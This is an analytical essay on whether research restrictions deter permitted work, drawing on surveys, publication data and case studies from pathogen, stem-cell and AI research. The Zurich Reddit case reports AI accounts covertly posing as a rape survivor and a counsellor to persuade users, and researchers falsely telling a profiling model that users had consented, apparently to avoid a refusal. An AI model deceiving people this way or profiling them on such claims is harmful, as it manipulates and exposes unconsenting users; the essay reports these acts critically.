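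## Surveys and output data: do researchers avoid permitted work?

Some researchers report giving up work that nobody had forbidden, and these projects don't appear in official records. Publication data show larger losses of research, but those losses followed fairly clear restrictions, so vagueness can't explain most of them.

### The people who explain the rules

Many scientists rely on a biosafety officer to tell them what a policy means. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met for two days in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the US government's 2024 pathogen policy, due to take effect seven months later. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed more than 200,000 words of transcripts from the meeting.

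Participants had trouble interpreting some of the policy's terms. It covered research that others could "directly" misapply, and one participant asked how anyone was supposed to define that word or "reasonably". "Highly transmissible" may mean one thing to an epidemiologist and another to a biosafety officer. Participants also couldn't agree on "pandemic", because HIV and the common cold both arguably qualify.

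Other phrases were clear but implausibly broad. The government's list included experiments that change which species or tissues a microbe infects. A participant said that people at their university do this all the time with low-risk organisms, and that reviewing every *E. coli* on campus would be a lot of work. The participant guessed that the drafters meant changes that help a microbe infect humans, but added, "It's not written there." A colleague at another university might guess differently. The July 2026 policy has much the same phrase.

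These complaints are surprising, because Lipsitch had praised the 2024 policy for its clarity. But he was comparing it with earlier rules, while the participants had to apply it to particular laboratories. One participant remembered the 2017 framework as more clear-cut, although Klotz and Koblentz had criticised it for losing clarity. People may find a rule clear simply because they have worked with it for years.

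Participants mostly wanted real cases, with an explanation of what had worried officials about each one. Staff could use these to train scientists and to justify the extra paperwork. One participant asked for a phone number to call with questions. Another said they had written to the White House about guidance that officials had promised for a related policy on synthetic DNA, and that the officials replied that there would be no more guidance and asked to hear what the institution ended up doing.

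Intelligence analysts attach levels of confidence to their assessments, and a participant thought the policy's drafters should do something similar with "potentially" and "highly likely". This would help to settle disputes over phrases such as "substantial risk".

The group was less sure about lists. One participant thought a list of agents would help people, but worried that they would treat everything outside it as "automatically okay". Others doubted that any definition could keep up with the science. A participant who was impatient with the whole discussion thought colleagues were getting so "hung up on words" that they were losing sight of what the policy was for.

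The organisers invited participants through professional networks, and Gillum and colleagues don't report how many people held each view. Participants also faced extra work without extra money, which gave them a reason to complain. But most supported the policy's aims, so their objections to its wording are fairly credible. The workshop is good evidence that trained staff found the rules hard to apply, though it doesn't show how many scientists dropped a project as a result. One participant expected lead scientists to become "wordsmiths" who describe their experiments in ways that avoid the policy.

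### Changing the words or changing the project

Scientists in another field had already avoided permitted work. In July 2003, Congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. Members of Congress questioned ten grants at a hearing that October. A congressional staffer then sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants that a conservative lobbying group had drawn up. NIH reviewed and defended every grant on it and cancelled none.

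For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed all 162 scientists whose grants had come under attack and interviewed 30 of them. Of the 82 who answered the survey, about half (51%) said they now removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One scientist wrote about "women at risk" instead of sex workers.

For 24% of respondents, the changes went beyond wording. Seven percent reframed their research, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences, and 17% dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Two people moved to jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

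About 14 of the 82 respondents (17%) said they had dropped a study. If none of the scientists who didn't respond had done so, that would still be about 9% of the 162 surveyed. The true share could be higher than 17%, since three people refused to take part because they feared that somebody might subpoena their answers. It could also be lower, because angry scientists may have been more willing to reply. Respondents were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and Kempner accepts that her study can't prove that the controversy caused those decisions.

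Only a third of respondents thought the controversy had made them less likely to win NIH funding, and all but eight had already applied to the agency again. Kempner found that scientists were confident partly because they had censored their own applications, and some had proposed safer projects. Counting applications would therefore have revealed little sign of a problem.

No rule had changed, so a clearer definition would not have helped these scientists. They were afraid of politicians and activists who had singled them out, as Penney's account of chilling effects would predict. The controversy also made some of them more determined. About a tenth felt proud to be on the list, and several called it a badge of honour, but even the defiant ones admitted to some self-censorship.

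The scientists' rewording also made research harder to monitor. Kempner couldn't use keyword searches to check whether NIH was funding less sex research, because applicants had removed the keywords. An official who screened AI proposals for "self-improving" would have the same difficulty finding relevant projects, including any dangerous ones, if nervous students began calling their agents "automated tuning".

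Kempner found no obvious difference between the scientists who censored themselves and those who became bolder, perhaps because her sample was small. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, based on answers from about 400 people, did find differences. Conservative professors were more reluctant than others to share their views on every contested conclusion in the survey, and men were more reluctant than women on nearly all of them. Students may have particular reason to worry about their peers. In surveys in the US, UK and Canada, 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings, compared with 9 to 25% of academics, according to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*. All these surveys concern unpopular conclusions, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to research rules.

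### Private red lines in language research

Some researchers avoid a topic because they think working on it would be wrong. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 22.7% of language researchers (only about ten people) said they limited misuse of their work by choosing tasks they thought were hard to misuse. One preferred "niche tasks" that they hoped nobody could generalise into something harmful. Another 31.8% took no steps to limit misuse.

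These researchers had drawn their own red lines and didn't say they feared punishment, so this isn't a chilling effect in the usual sense. They didn't explain how they decided which tasks were safe. Some may have avoided building tools for mass surveillance, while others may have given up harmless work because of a remote danger. Nobody reviews these private decisions, so any mistakes would go unnoticed.

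They also had limited help. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support for preventing misuse, and 14% had no access to any. Although 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, only 46% thought about it often or always. The survey ran from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so AI researchers may now think about misuse much more.

To measure a chilling effect, a survey would have to cover specific abandoned projects as well as whether people avoid risky topics. Researchers would need to describe the last project they gave up, name the rule or person they were worried about, and say whether they had asked anyone for permission. An independent panel could then judge whether the rules allowed the project. Without the panel's judgment, the survey would count people who correctly obeyed a prohibition along with those who misunderstood it.

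### A conversation before the money arrives

Stanford University has tried to reach AI researchers while their plans are still easy to change. In 2020 it set up an Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before they receive grants from a large AI funding programme at the university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the process worked in its first year:

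1. Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks of their project to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain how their design will reduce those risks.
2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it would like to support on scientific merit.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these proposals. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
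4. The panel clears the project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the programme takes the final decision and releases the money.

The reviewers consider the long-range effects that an IRB has to leave out. When one team proposed AI tutors for schools, the panel asked whether the system might replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, and employers could use such a tool to spy on their staff. That team agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project.

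The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns and eventually supported all 41 projects. In a survey of the teams with smaller grants, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. But 37% of those whom the panel had cleared without further discussion would do so only if the programme required it.

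The 58% may include some very small changes. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made, and six others expected the process to influence projects still at an early stage. One engineer described reorganising a buildings project around privacy. Bernstein and colleagues, some of whom run the review, also had no record of what researchers thought beforehand. A few participants had applied to the programme because of the ethics process, while anyone the process put off would not have been in the survey.

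It is still encouraging that researchers did not become hostile to a panel that influenced their funding and raised so many concerns. The deterrence calculation suggests a reason. A flag usually led to some extra writing and a conversation, and every project in the first year went ahead. Researchers might feel differently if the panel often recommended rejection. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects, and some of the engineers Stanford interviewed were uneasy about giving the panel a veto.

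The participants mainly complained, much as the biosafety officers in Reno had, that they wanted examples and more specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher said the panel hadn't helped with the hardest part, deciding how serious a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it. Researchers were also unsure what the new process was for. Fourteen of the 35 statements for smaller grants discussed matters an IRB would normally handle, such as consent and data security.

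Stanford HAI (2024) reported to the National Science Foundation that, by November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. The organisers had added examples of risks to the form. These helped one team, whose software predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, realise that people could use it to design poisons. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel for more help. The panel's staff then began writing a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

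The reviewers identified a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the AI projects. That rate is reasonable for a process meant to start conversations, but "somebody could misuse this" would be unworkable as a red line, because a funder that applied it would have to reject about three in five projects, including medical tools and teaching software. Stanford HAI says the panel tells the funder if a project's benefits don't seem to outweigh its risks, but doesn't report how often this has happened.

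The student with the self-running agent would face such a review only when applying for a grant. The panel could ask who approves each change to the agent, and the answer might lead to a safer design even if nobody had yet defined self-improving AI.

### More papers, but fewer per dollar

Dias and colleagues (2010) used publication records to study two American laws passed after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* explains that the laws restricted who could work with certain dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, and added many procedural steps.

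Papers on two select agents, anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, increased markedly after 2002, and new authors entered the field. The government had greatly increased funding for this research, which seems to have attracted more scientists than the laws deterred.

Dias and colleagues therefore measured how many papers scientists produced per million dollars of funding. Their comparison was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause serious infections but that the laws did not cover. *Pathogen Security* reports the figures in the second and third columns below. The last two columns show how many papers there would have been if output per dollar had fallen only as fast as it did for *Klebsiella*, and how far the real figure was below that.

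| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Expected from the *Klebsiella* trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 11.1 | 73% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 9.2 | 34% |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | – | – |

Without the comparison with *Klebsiella*, the fall would appear to be 57% for Ebola and 82% for anthrax. The adjustment matters a good deal, but accounts of it conflict, because Graber says the figure for *Klebsiella* stayed the same. In both accounts, papers on select agents became more expensive relative to papers on *Klebsiella*.

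It is less clear that the laws were responsible. *Pathogen Security* points out that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and some kinds cost much more than others. A sudden increase in funding can also temporarily reduce output per dollar, as laboratories buy equipment and train new people before they have anything to publish. Comparison with a single other microbe can't rule this out, especially if funding for research on that microbe didn't grow in the same way.

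Even if the laws caused the whole shortfall, it would be weak evidence of a chilling effect, because a scientist could easily find out that anthrax was a select agent and *Klebsiella* was not. The shortfall would have come mainly from the security checks, paperwork and delays involved in following the rules. Scientists who spend a month on these may have less time for permitted work, but they are not avoiding it.

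### Stem cells after August 2001

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells that scientists keep growing in the laboratory. Researchers could still create and study newer lines with non-federal money. The limit depended mainly on a date, so it was close to a bright-line rule.

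In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much research the United States lost because of the policy. They took the field's most important early papers from a 2001 NIH report and counted the later papers that cited them. A scientist who works with embryonic stem cells would almost certainly cite at least one of these early papers, so the citations are a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of research activity.

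Stem-cell research was growing quickly, so they had to estimate how fast it would have grown without the policy rather than simply compare the years before and after the announcement. Their main comparison was with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was another major discovery of the same period and that the policy did not affect. They also compared American scientists with those in other countries, because a scientific setback would presumably have slowed everyone down.

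As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose American scientists publish 100 papers a year in each field before the policy. A few years later they publish 200 on RNA interference and 125 on stem cells. If the two fields would have grown at the same rate without the policy, there would have been 200 stem-cell papers. The shortfall is therefore 75 papers, or 37.5%, even though stem-cell output grew by 25%.

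Furman and colleagues estimated that American output fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States recovered between 2004 and 2007. Output from scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign partners fell less than purely American work. Furman and colleagues concluded from these patterns and from conversations with researchers that leading universities had found other sources of money, while some scientists had joined colleagues in countries with looser rules.

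The result depends on how well the two fields match. RNA interference, whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 2006, may have been an unusually successful field, in which case stem-cell research might have lagged behind it anyway. Comparing the United States with other countries reduces this problem, because an exceptional field should attract scientists everywhere. The estimate is considerably stronger evidence than the one for select agents, which used a single microbe as the only control for everything else that changed after 2001.

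### Separating vagueness from restriction

Scientists could check the age of a cell line much more easily than they can judge the likelihood of "significant negative societal consequences", yet American stem-cell research fell far below its expected level. A clear rule can therefore greatly reduce research by taking away funding that scientists need. If pathogen research declines after the July 2026 policy, vague wording may not be the only cause.

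The 35 to 40% includes both research that scientists could no longer afford, because the government had deliberately withdrawn funding, and any research on approved lines that they gave up out of caution. Only the second would be a chilling effect, and citation counts can't isolate it because papers on old and new cell lines cite the same early work.

Uncertainty may also have caused some of the early losses. Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed human embryos since 1995, but it was unclear whether the ban covered work on stem cells derived from them. James Thomson used money from a biotechnology company when he first isolated the cells in 1998. NIH invited grant proposals in August 2000, but the new administration put them on hold while it reviewed the policy. A scientist who published nothing on stem cells in 2002 might have given up on the field during this period,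 before there was a clear limit.

Once the limit was clear, scientists knew which experiments needed private money or a foreign partner, and this probably helped them recover. A vague rule makes such planning harder because a laboratory may not know which projects to pay for separately. The 2001 policy only withheld federal money, so scientists who found other funding were within the rules. Under a red line, the same recovery would have been a bad sign, because moving experiments that could start a pandemic to a private laboratory or another country would have left the danger in place.

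In Kempner's nearly opposite case, nobody lost funding and no rule changed, but about one in six respondents dropped a study or did not renew it. Clear restrictions can evidently reduce research, and so can fear without any restriction. Neither case shows how much permitted research a vague rule deters.

To estimate how much permitted work scientists avoid because a rule is unclear, a study would need a rule that became clearer without becoming stricter or more lenient. Suppose an agency publishes 20 worked examples without changing its definition, and some of them confirm that common types of experiment are allowed. If scientists then propose more of those experiments, and proposals in a similar field outside the rule don't increase, the difference is a fair estimate of how much permitted work they had been avoiding.

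The guidance on the July 2026 policy could provide such a test if agencies have kept records of what scientists proposed before the guidance appeared. The comparison would be harder to interpret if NIH ended its suspensions of pathogen projects at about the same time. A tuberculosis researcher who applies again next year might be responding to a clearer definition or to news that NIH was funding tuberculosis research again.

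## Case reports: when could the researchers have known?

Researchers can cross a red line for at least three reasons. A rule may apply to the project but be ambiguous even to careful readers (a failure of clarity), there may be no rule that applies (a failure of scope), or nobody may ask whether the project could be dangerous (a failure of attention). Better wording directly helps only with failures of clarity.

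| Case | Rule in force when the work began | First known objection | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu studies, disputed in 2011 | An advisory list of worrying experiments | After the experiments, before publication | Scope |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Only the company's general principles | When OpenAI announced that it was withholding the model | Scope |
| Boston University's coronavirus study, 2022 | The 2017 framework for federally funded research | After the team posted its results | Clarity |
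| Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model, 2022 | No review rule for molecules designed on a computer | After publication | Attention |
| University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, disclosed in 2025 | The forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and an ethics committee's advice | Before the experiment began | None of the three |

### Bird flu, 2011

The two teams that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals had set out to find the genetic changes that would give the virus this ability, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe. They could also have seen a warning in the Fink committee's list, which included making a microbe easier to spread. But the list was only advisory, and the US government, which funded the research, had not yet issued its first dual-use policy.

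So the main argument was about publication. An advisory board of scientists first recommended publishing both papers without some of the details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* recounts how officials called the board back in early 2012 because this compromise wouldn't work. It had to choose between publishing everything and nothing, and voted to publish both papers. H5N1 researchers also stopped work voluntarily while officials wrote rules for funding it, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, but the altered viruses already existed by then.

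Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the teams, argued that the work had already proved useful, for example by showing that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines. He also denied that safer methods could replace it. Lipsitch doubted the benefits because he thought laboratory findings about flu could mislead people. One mutation, for example, had crippled a common flu virus in the laboratory but later gave an evolved version of it an advantage in nature.

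If the Fink committee's list had been binding, the teams would have had to ask permission before starting. They would probably have received it, since the heads of NIH and of the institute that funded the work both argued for publishing the papers in full. But with a clear rule, the argument would have taken place before the work began, when reviewers could have asked for a safer design.

### GPT-2, 2019

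In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any topic. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam, or to impersonate others online. It then released three larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model.

Nobody outside OpenAI had a rule about releasing models like GPT-2. In its charter, published a year earlier, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but it did not specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The engineers also had to train GPT-2 to learn how well it wrote.

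The objections were the reverse of those to the bird flu studies. Some academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that outsiders couldn't check its claims without the model. OpenAI replied that a gradual release gave people time to prepare and might help laboratories develop norms for publishing risky work. In August, two computer science graduates trained their own version using about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

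The decision to withhold GPT-2 looks like a false positive, though it did little harm because researchers waited only nine months. A criterion written before training, such as how often readers mistook the model's text for a person's, might not have changed the decision, but critics could have argued about a measurement instead of OpenAI's motives.

### Boston University, 2022

Researchers at Boston University wanted to know why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild. They combined omicron's spike protein with the rest of an older strain and tested the hybrid on mice. Omicron killed none of the mice infected with it, the hybrid killed 80%, and the older strain killed all. Fox News reported that the university claimed to have made a more lethal strain.

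Gillum and Vogel (2022), who later helped run the workshop in Reno, report that the university said it had not consulted the federal institute NIAID because the government had not directly funded the experiment and the experiment had not made a virus more dangerous. Institutional reviewers and Boston's health officials had vetted the work. NIAID still promised to look into it after the outcry.

The hybrid was deadlier than omicron and less deadly than the older strain. Under the 2017 framework, the question was whether researchers could reasonably expect to make an "enhanced" pathogen, and either virus could plausibly serve as the baseline. The team could have thought this through beforehand, since the obvious guess was that the hybrid would fall between its two parents. On that guess, the experiment would not have needed federal review if the baseline was the older strain, but probably would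 have if it was omicron.

Another team had the same difficulty, with worse consequences. A scientist who spoke anonymously to Undark had weakened the original COVID-19 virus for safety and then added mutations found in nature. The modified virus spread better in Petri dishes than the weakened one but not as well as the original. The team applied for federal money in February 2022 and argued that the project didn't need special review. NIH disagreed. The reviewers supplied no template, so "we had to craft what we thought they wanted", the scientist said. The reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, 29 months after the application, partly because the results might no longer be useful after the delay.

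One sentence naming the baseline would have helped both teams. It might not have stopped the Boston experiment, because a rule-maker could reasonably choose the deadlier parent as the baseline, but the university would have known whether to call NIAID. The funding question would remain, because the framework would not have applied if the government had paid for none of the work, however dangerous the hybrid was.

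### A drug-discovery model, 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used an AI model to propose new medicines, and normally had it avoid molecules likely to be toxic. Then the company was invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about how people could misuse AI in drug discovery. "The thought had never previously struck us," the researchers wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*.

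For *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a colleague set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of research on cancer drugs.

The researchers had all the relevant facts years earlier. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they had already used the software to look for Alzheimer's treatments that act on the same target in the body as a nerve agent. NIH grants supported the research, but an official applying the dual-use policy would have checked for 15 named agents and toxins and had no reason to ask about a program that designs medicines.

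The researchers began thinking about misuse because of a conference invitation; no rule had prompted them to. A funder could prompt the same thinking with one question on a form, such as "What would happen if somebody reversed the goal of this system?" The examples on Stanford's form later had a similar effect on a team that predicts chemical toxicity.

A clear prohibition might have been worse than a question. A ban on research intended to find toxic molecules would have stopped the exercise that alerted the field, but it would not have affected the earlier work, because the researchers were then looking for medicines.

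The researchers defended the exercise as "a wake-up call". Nobody made the molecules, and they left the operational details out of the paper. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and pointed out that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. He may be right that the practical danger was small. The exercise tested how easily someone could redirect the model, not whether the molecules would work as weapons. Even if he is right, the researchers had spent years on this work without asking whether it could be misused.

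### The Reddit experiment, 2024–2025

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,532 comments there without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in about 43% of them. It posed as a rape survivor in one and as a trauma counsellor in another. For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

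The researchers had plenty of warning. In April 2024 they asked a university ethics committee to review four studies on political polarisation, only one of which used AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

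The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that one of them had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule but thought the topic important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and urged platforms to get better at detecting AI-run accounts. They later apologised and decided not to publish.

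The researchers understood the rule and chose to break it, so it is hard to call this a failure of clarity. Their instructions to the profiling model falsely claimed that the users "have provided informed consent", presumably because they expected the model to refuse otherwise.

The ethics committee had asked the right questions, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee, as the CMV Mod Team complained. In a statement reported in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Yet the university's ethics commission told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator. The commission also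 initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, described what she would have checked before the experiment in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025):

1. Are the risks no greater than people face in daily life?
2. Is there no other scientific method that could answer the question?
3. Is the knowledge worth going without consent?
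4. Will the researchers tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data?
5. Have the moderators agreed, as a head teacher would have to for a study in a school?

Hurst admits she might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist, which would probably have failed the first test. A committee could have settled the fifth test with one email, because it depends on a fact rather than a prediction.

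The researchers' defence is strongest on the second test. They wanted to study persuasion in a natural setting, because paid volunteers know they are being watched. Later work suggests that the setting matters, but not that researchers must experiment on strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, obtained informed consent and found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbot conditions. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

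A clearer criterion would probably not have stopped the Zurich researchers. Stopping them would have required a committee with the power to refuse and a rule that they get fresh approval when they changed their method.

### Projects that nobody heard about

These five cases became well known because somebody was alarmed or offended, so they can't be used to estimate how often researchers misjudge a project. For that, we would also need to know how many similar projects there were. The cases may also overrepresent ambiguous rules, which people can argue about in public, and underrepresent failures of attention, which may go unnoticed. The toxic-molecule case came to light because the researchers reported it themselves.

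Researchers who quietly drop a project rarely leave a record. Undark found one such case by interviewing Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher who reduced her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory in 2015. Two years later, she received a shipment of bird flu viruses that had been weakened for safety. Her university's biosafety officers insisted that the viruses were select agents and brought the police to confiscate them. The FBI called, and she hired a lawyer. By her account, the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed all appropriate procedures. Lakdawala now avoids attracting that kind of attention. Select agents are on a published list, but even a bright-line rule can cause a frightening false alarm if people disagree about whether a weakened version counts.

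Correct clearances are almost as hard to find. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes a system that writes scientific papers. Its developers submitted some of these papers to an ICLR workshop after obtaining approval from a university ethics board and the cooperation of the conference's leaders. The reviewers knew that a few submissions came from AI, though not which ones, and could decline to review them. The developers withdrew every AI-written paper afterwards. The article covers these steps in one paragraph near the end. The developers did most of what Hurst wanted from the Zurich researchers, but anyone who studied only scandals would miss this case.

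## Writing criteria from a prohibition

To turn a prohibition into criteria, a rule-maker has to choose a fact that researchers can check before they start and that corresponds reasonably well to the danger. People have tried this for human embryos, mirror bacteria, pathogen data, AI products and AI research. Each choice made some cases easy to decide and left others out.

### Stopping at a visible stage

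In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about that age, and the embryo can then no longer split into twins. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the limit British law. It bans keeping an embryo once the streak has appeared, which it presumes happens by day 14, not counting any time the embryo is frozen.

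An embryologist can follow the 14-day rule by counting days. People who disagree about when an embryo acquires moral status can still agree on whether 14 days have passed. For decades the limit restricted little research, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive in the lab for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research.

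Counting days doesn't work for embryo models, which scientists build from stem cells. Some resemble an embryo of about two weeks, but nobody fertilised an egg to make them, so there is no first day to count from.

Mirror life is harder because the danger lies at the end of a long series of mostly harmless experiments. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), 38 scientists wrote in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Think Global Health reported that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025.

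Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, agreed with the ban but complained that the *Science* article gave little guidance on earlier work. One reader might think it allowed everything up to the point where making a mirror bacterium was almost trivial. Another might think it ruled out anything that could ever help, which would include much of biochemistry. They proposed five places where research could stop, before anyone makes:

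1. an ordinary ribosome (the molecular machine that builds a cell's proteins) from scratch;
2. a mirror ribosome;
3. a membrane or cell wall with mirror machinery inside it;
4. a mirror cell that can reproduce;
5. a mirror cell that can live outside tightly controlled conditions.

They thought building a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now, though they didn't formally endorse any line. A mirror cell couldn't live without a mirror ribosome, so chemists could safely make other mirror parts, and it would be obvious when somebody had built the ribosome. They contrasted this with a proposal to allow gene editing only for "serious" disease, which leaves people arguing about whether deafness counts. The line between editing a patient's body cells and making changes that descendants inherit has lasted 50 years, partly because anyone can understand it.

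The ban on making a mirror ribosome doesn't cover know-how. A laboratory could perfect the method on ordinary ribosomes, which the ban permits, and then need only repeat it with mirror-image ingredients. The ban is also less clear for a chemist who plans to make just one part of a mirror ribosome. At least one laboratory has already made some parts, and a ban on the complete ribosome doesn't specify which additional part would violate it.

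Scientists haven't agreed on this line. By September 2025 they were debating in *Nature* whether even research on mirror molecules should stop (*Mirror Life*, 2025). At a workshop that month, one participant suggested the mirror ribosome as a red line because it might lead to a system that copies itself, while others pointed to large technical hurdles between a ribosome and a living organism (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). In February 2026, WHO attributed the ribosome line only to "some scientists". It was firmer about what is permitted, describing mirror-image molecules as "not a focus of concern". That phrase will probably be more useful to most chemists in the field than the red line.

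Researchers would give up little by accepting a limit on mirror life now. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says it may be 10 to 30 years away, and scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody whose long-term goal was to create it. Embryologists were in a similar position in 1984. Researchers would give up more by accepting a limit on self-improving AI, because many have already started working on it.

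### Sorting the ingredients

A rule-maker can also look at what goes into a project. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data that people could use to train AI models.

| Level | Typical data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
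| BDL-2 | Measurements of how potential animal-pandemic viruses infect different species, survive outdoors or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | Measurements showing which variants of potential pandemic viruses spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains |

Restrictions would increase with each level. For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure facility and get back only results that somebody had checked.

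There is some evidence that data matter in this way. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the genomes they trained the model on, and it did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When researchers trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

Biologists usually know what they are going to measure, so they could look up most of the listed data types before starting. But Bloomfield and colleagues define each restricted level by what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data, which researchers would have to forecast. The same wording caused trouble in the 2017 pathogen framework. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and want technical documents that turn them into objective classifications.

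All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria would fall into BDL-0. The scheme would also miss some dangerous models if sequences alone were enough to train them. Some models already predict viral fitness without the laboratory measurements that define the upper levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the scheme if this approach worked more widely.

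### Drawing the line with examples

The EU AI Act bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or movements, except for medical or safety reasons. The meanings of "infer" and "emotion" are debatable. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain both terms, and the Act's other prohibitions, with examples of what is and isn't banned.

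| Outside the ban | Prohibited | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | An employer's system concludes from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Whether the system infers an emotion |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Whose emotions they are |
| A system infers emotion from what an employee writes | A system infers emotion from how an employee types | Whether it uses bodily or behavioural data |
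| A shopping mall uses live face recognition to find shoplifters | The mall does the same on behalf of the police | Whether this is law enforcement |

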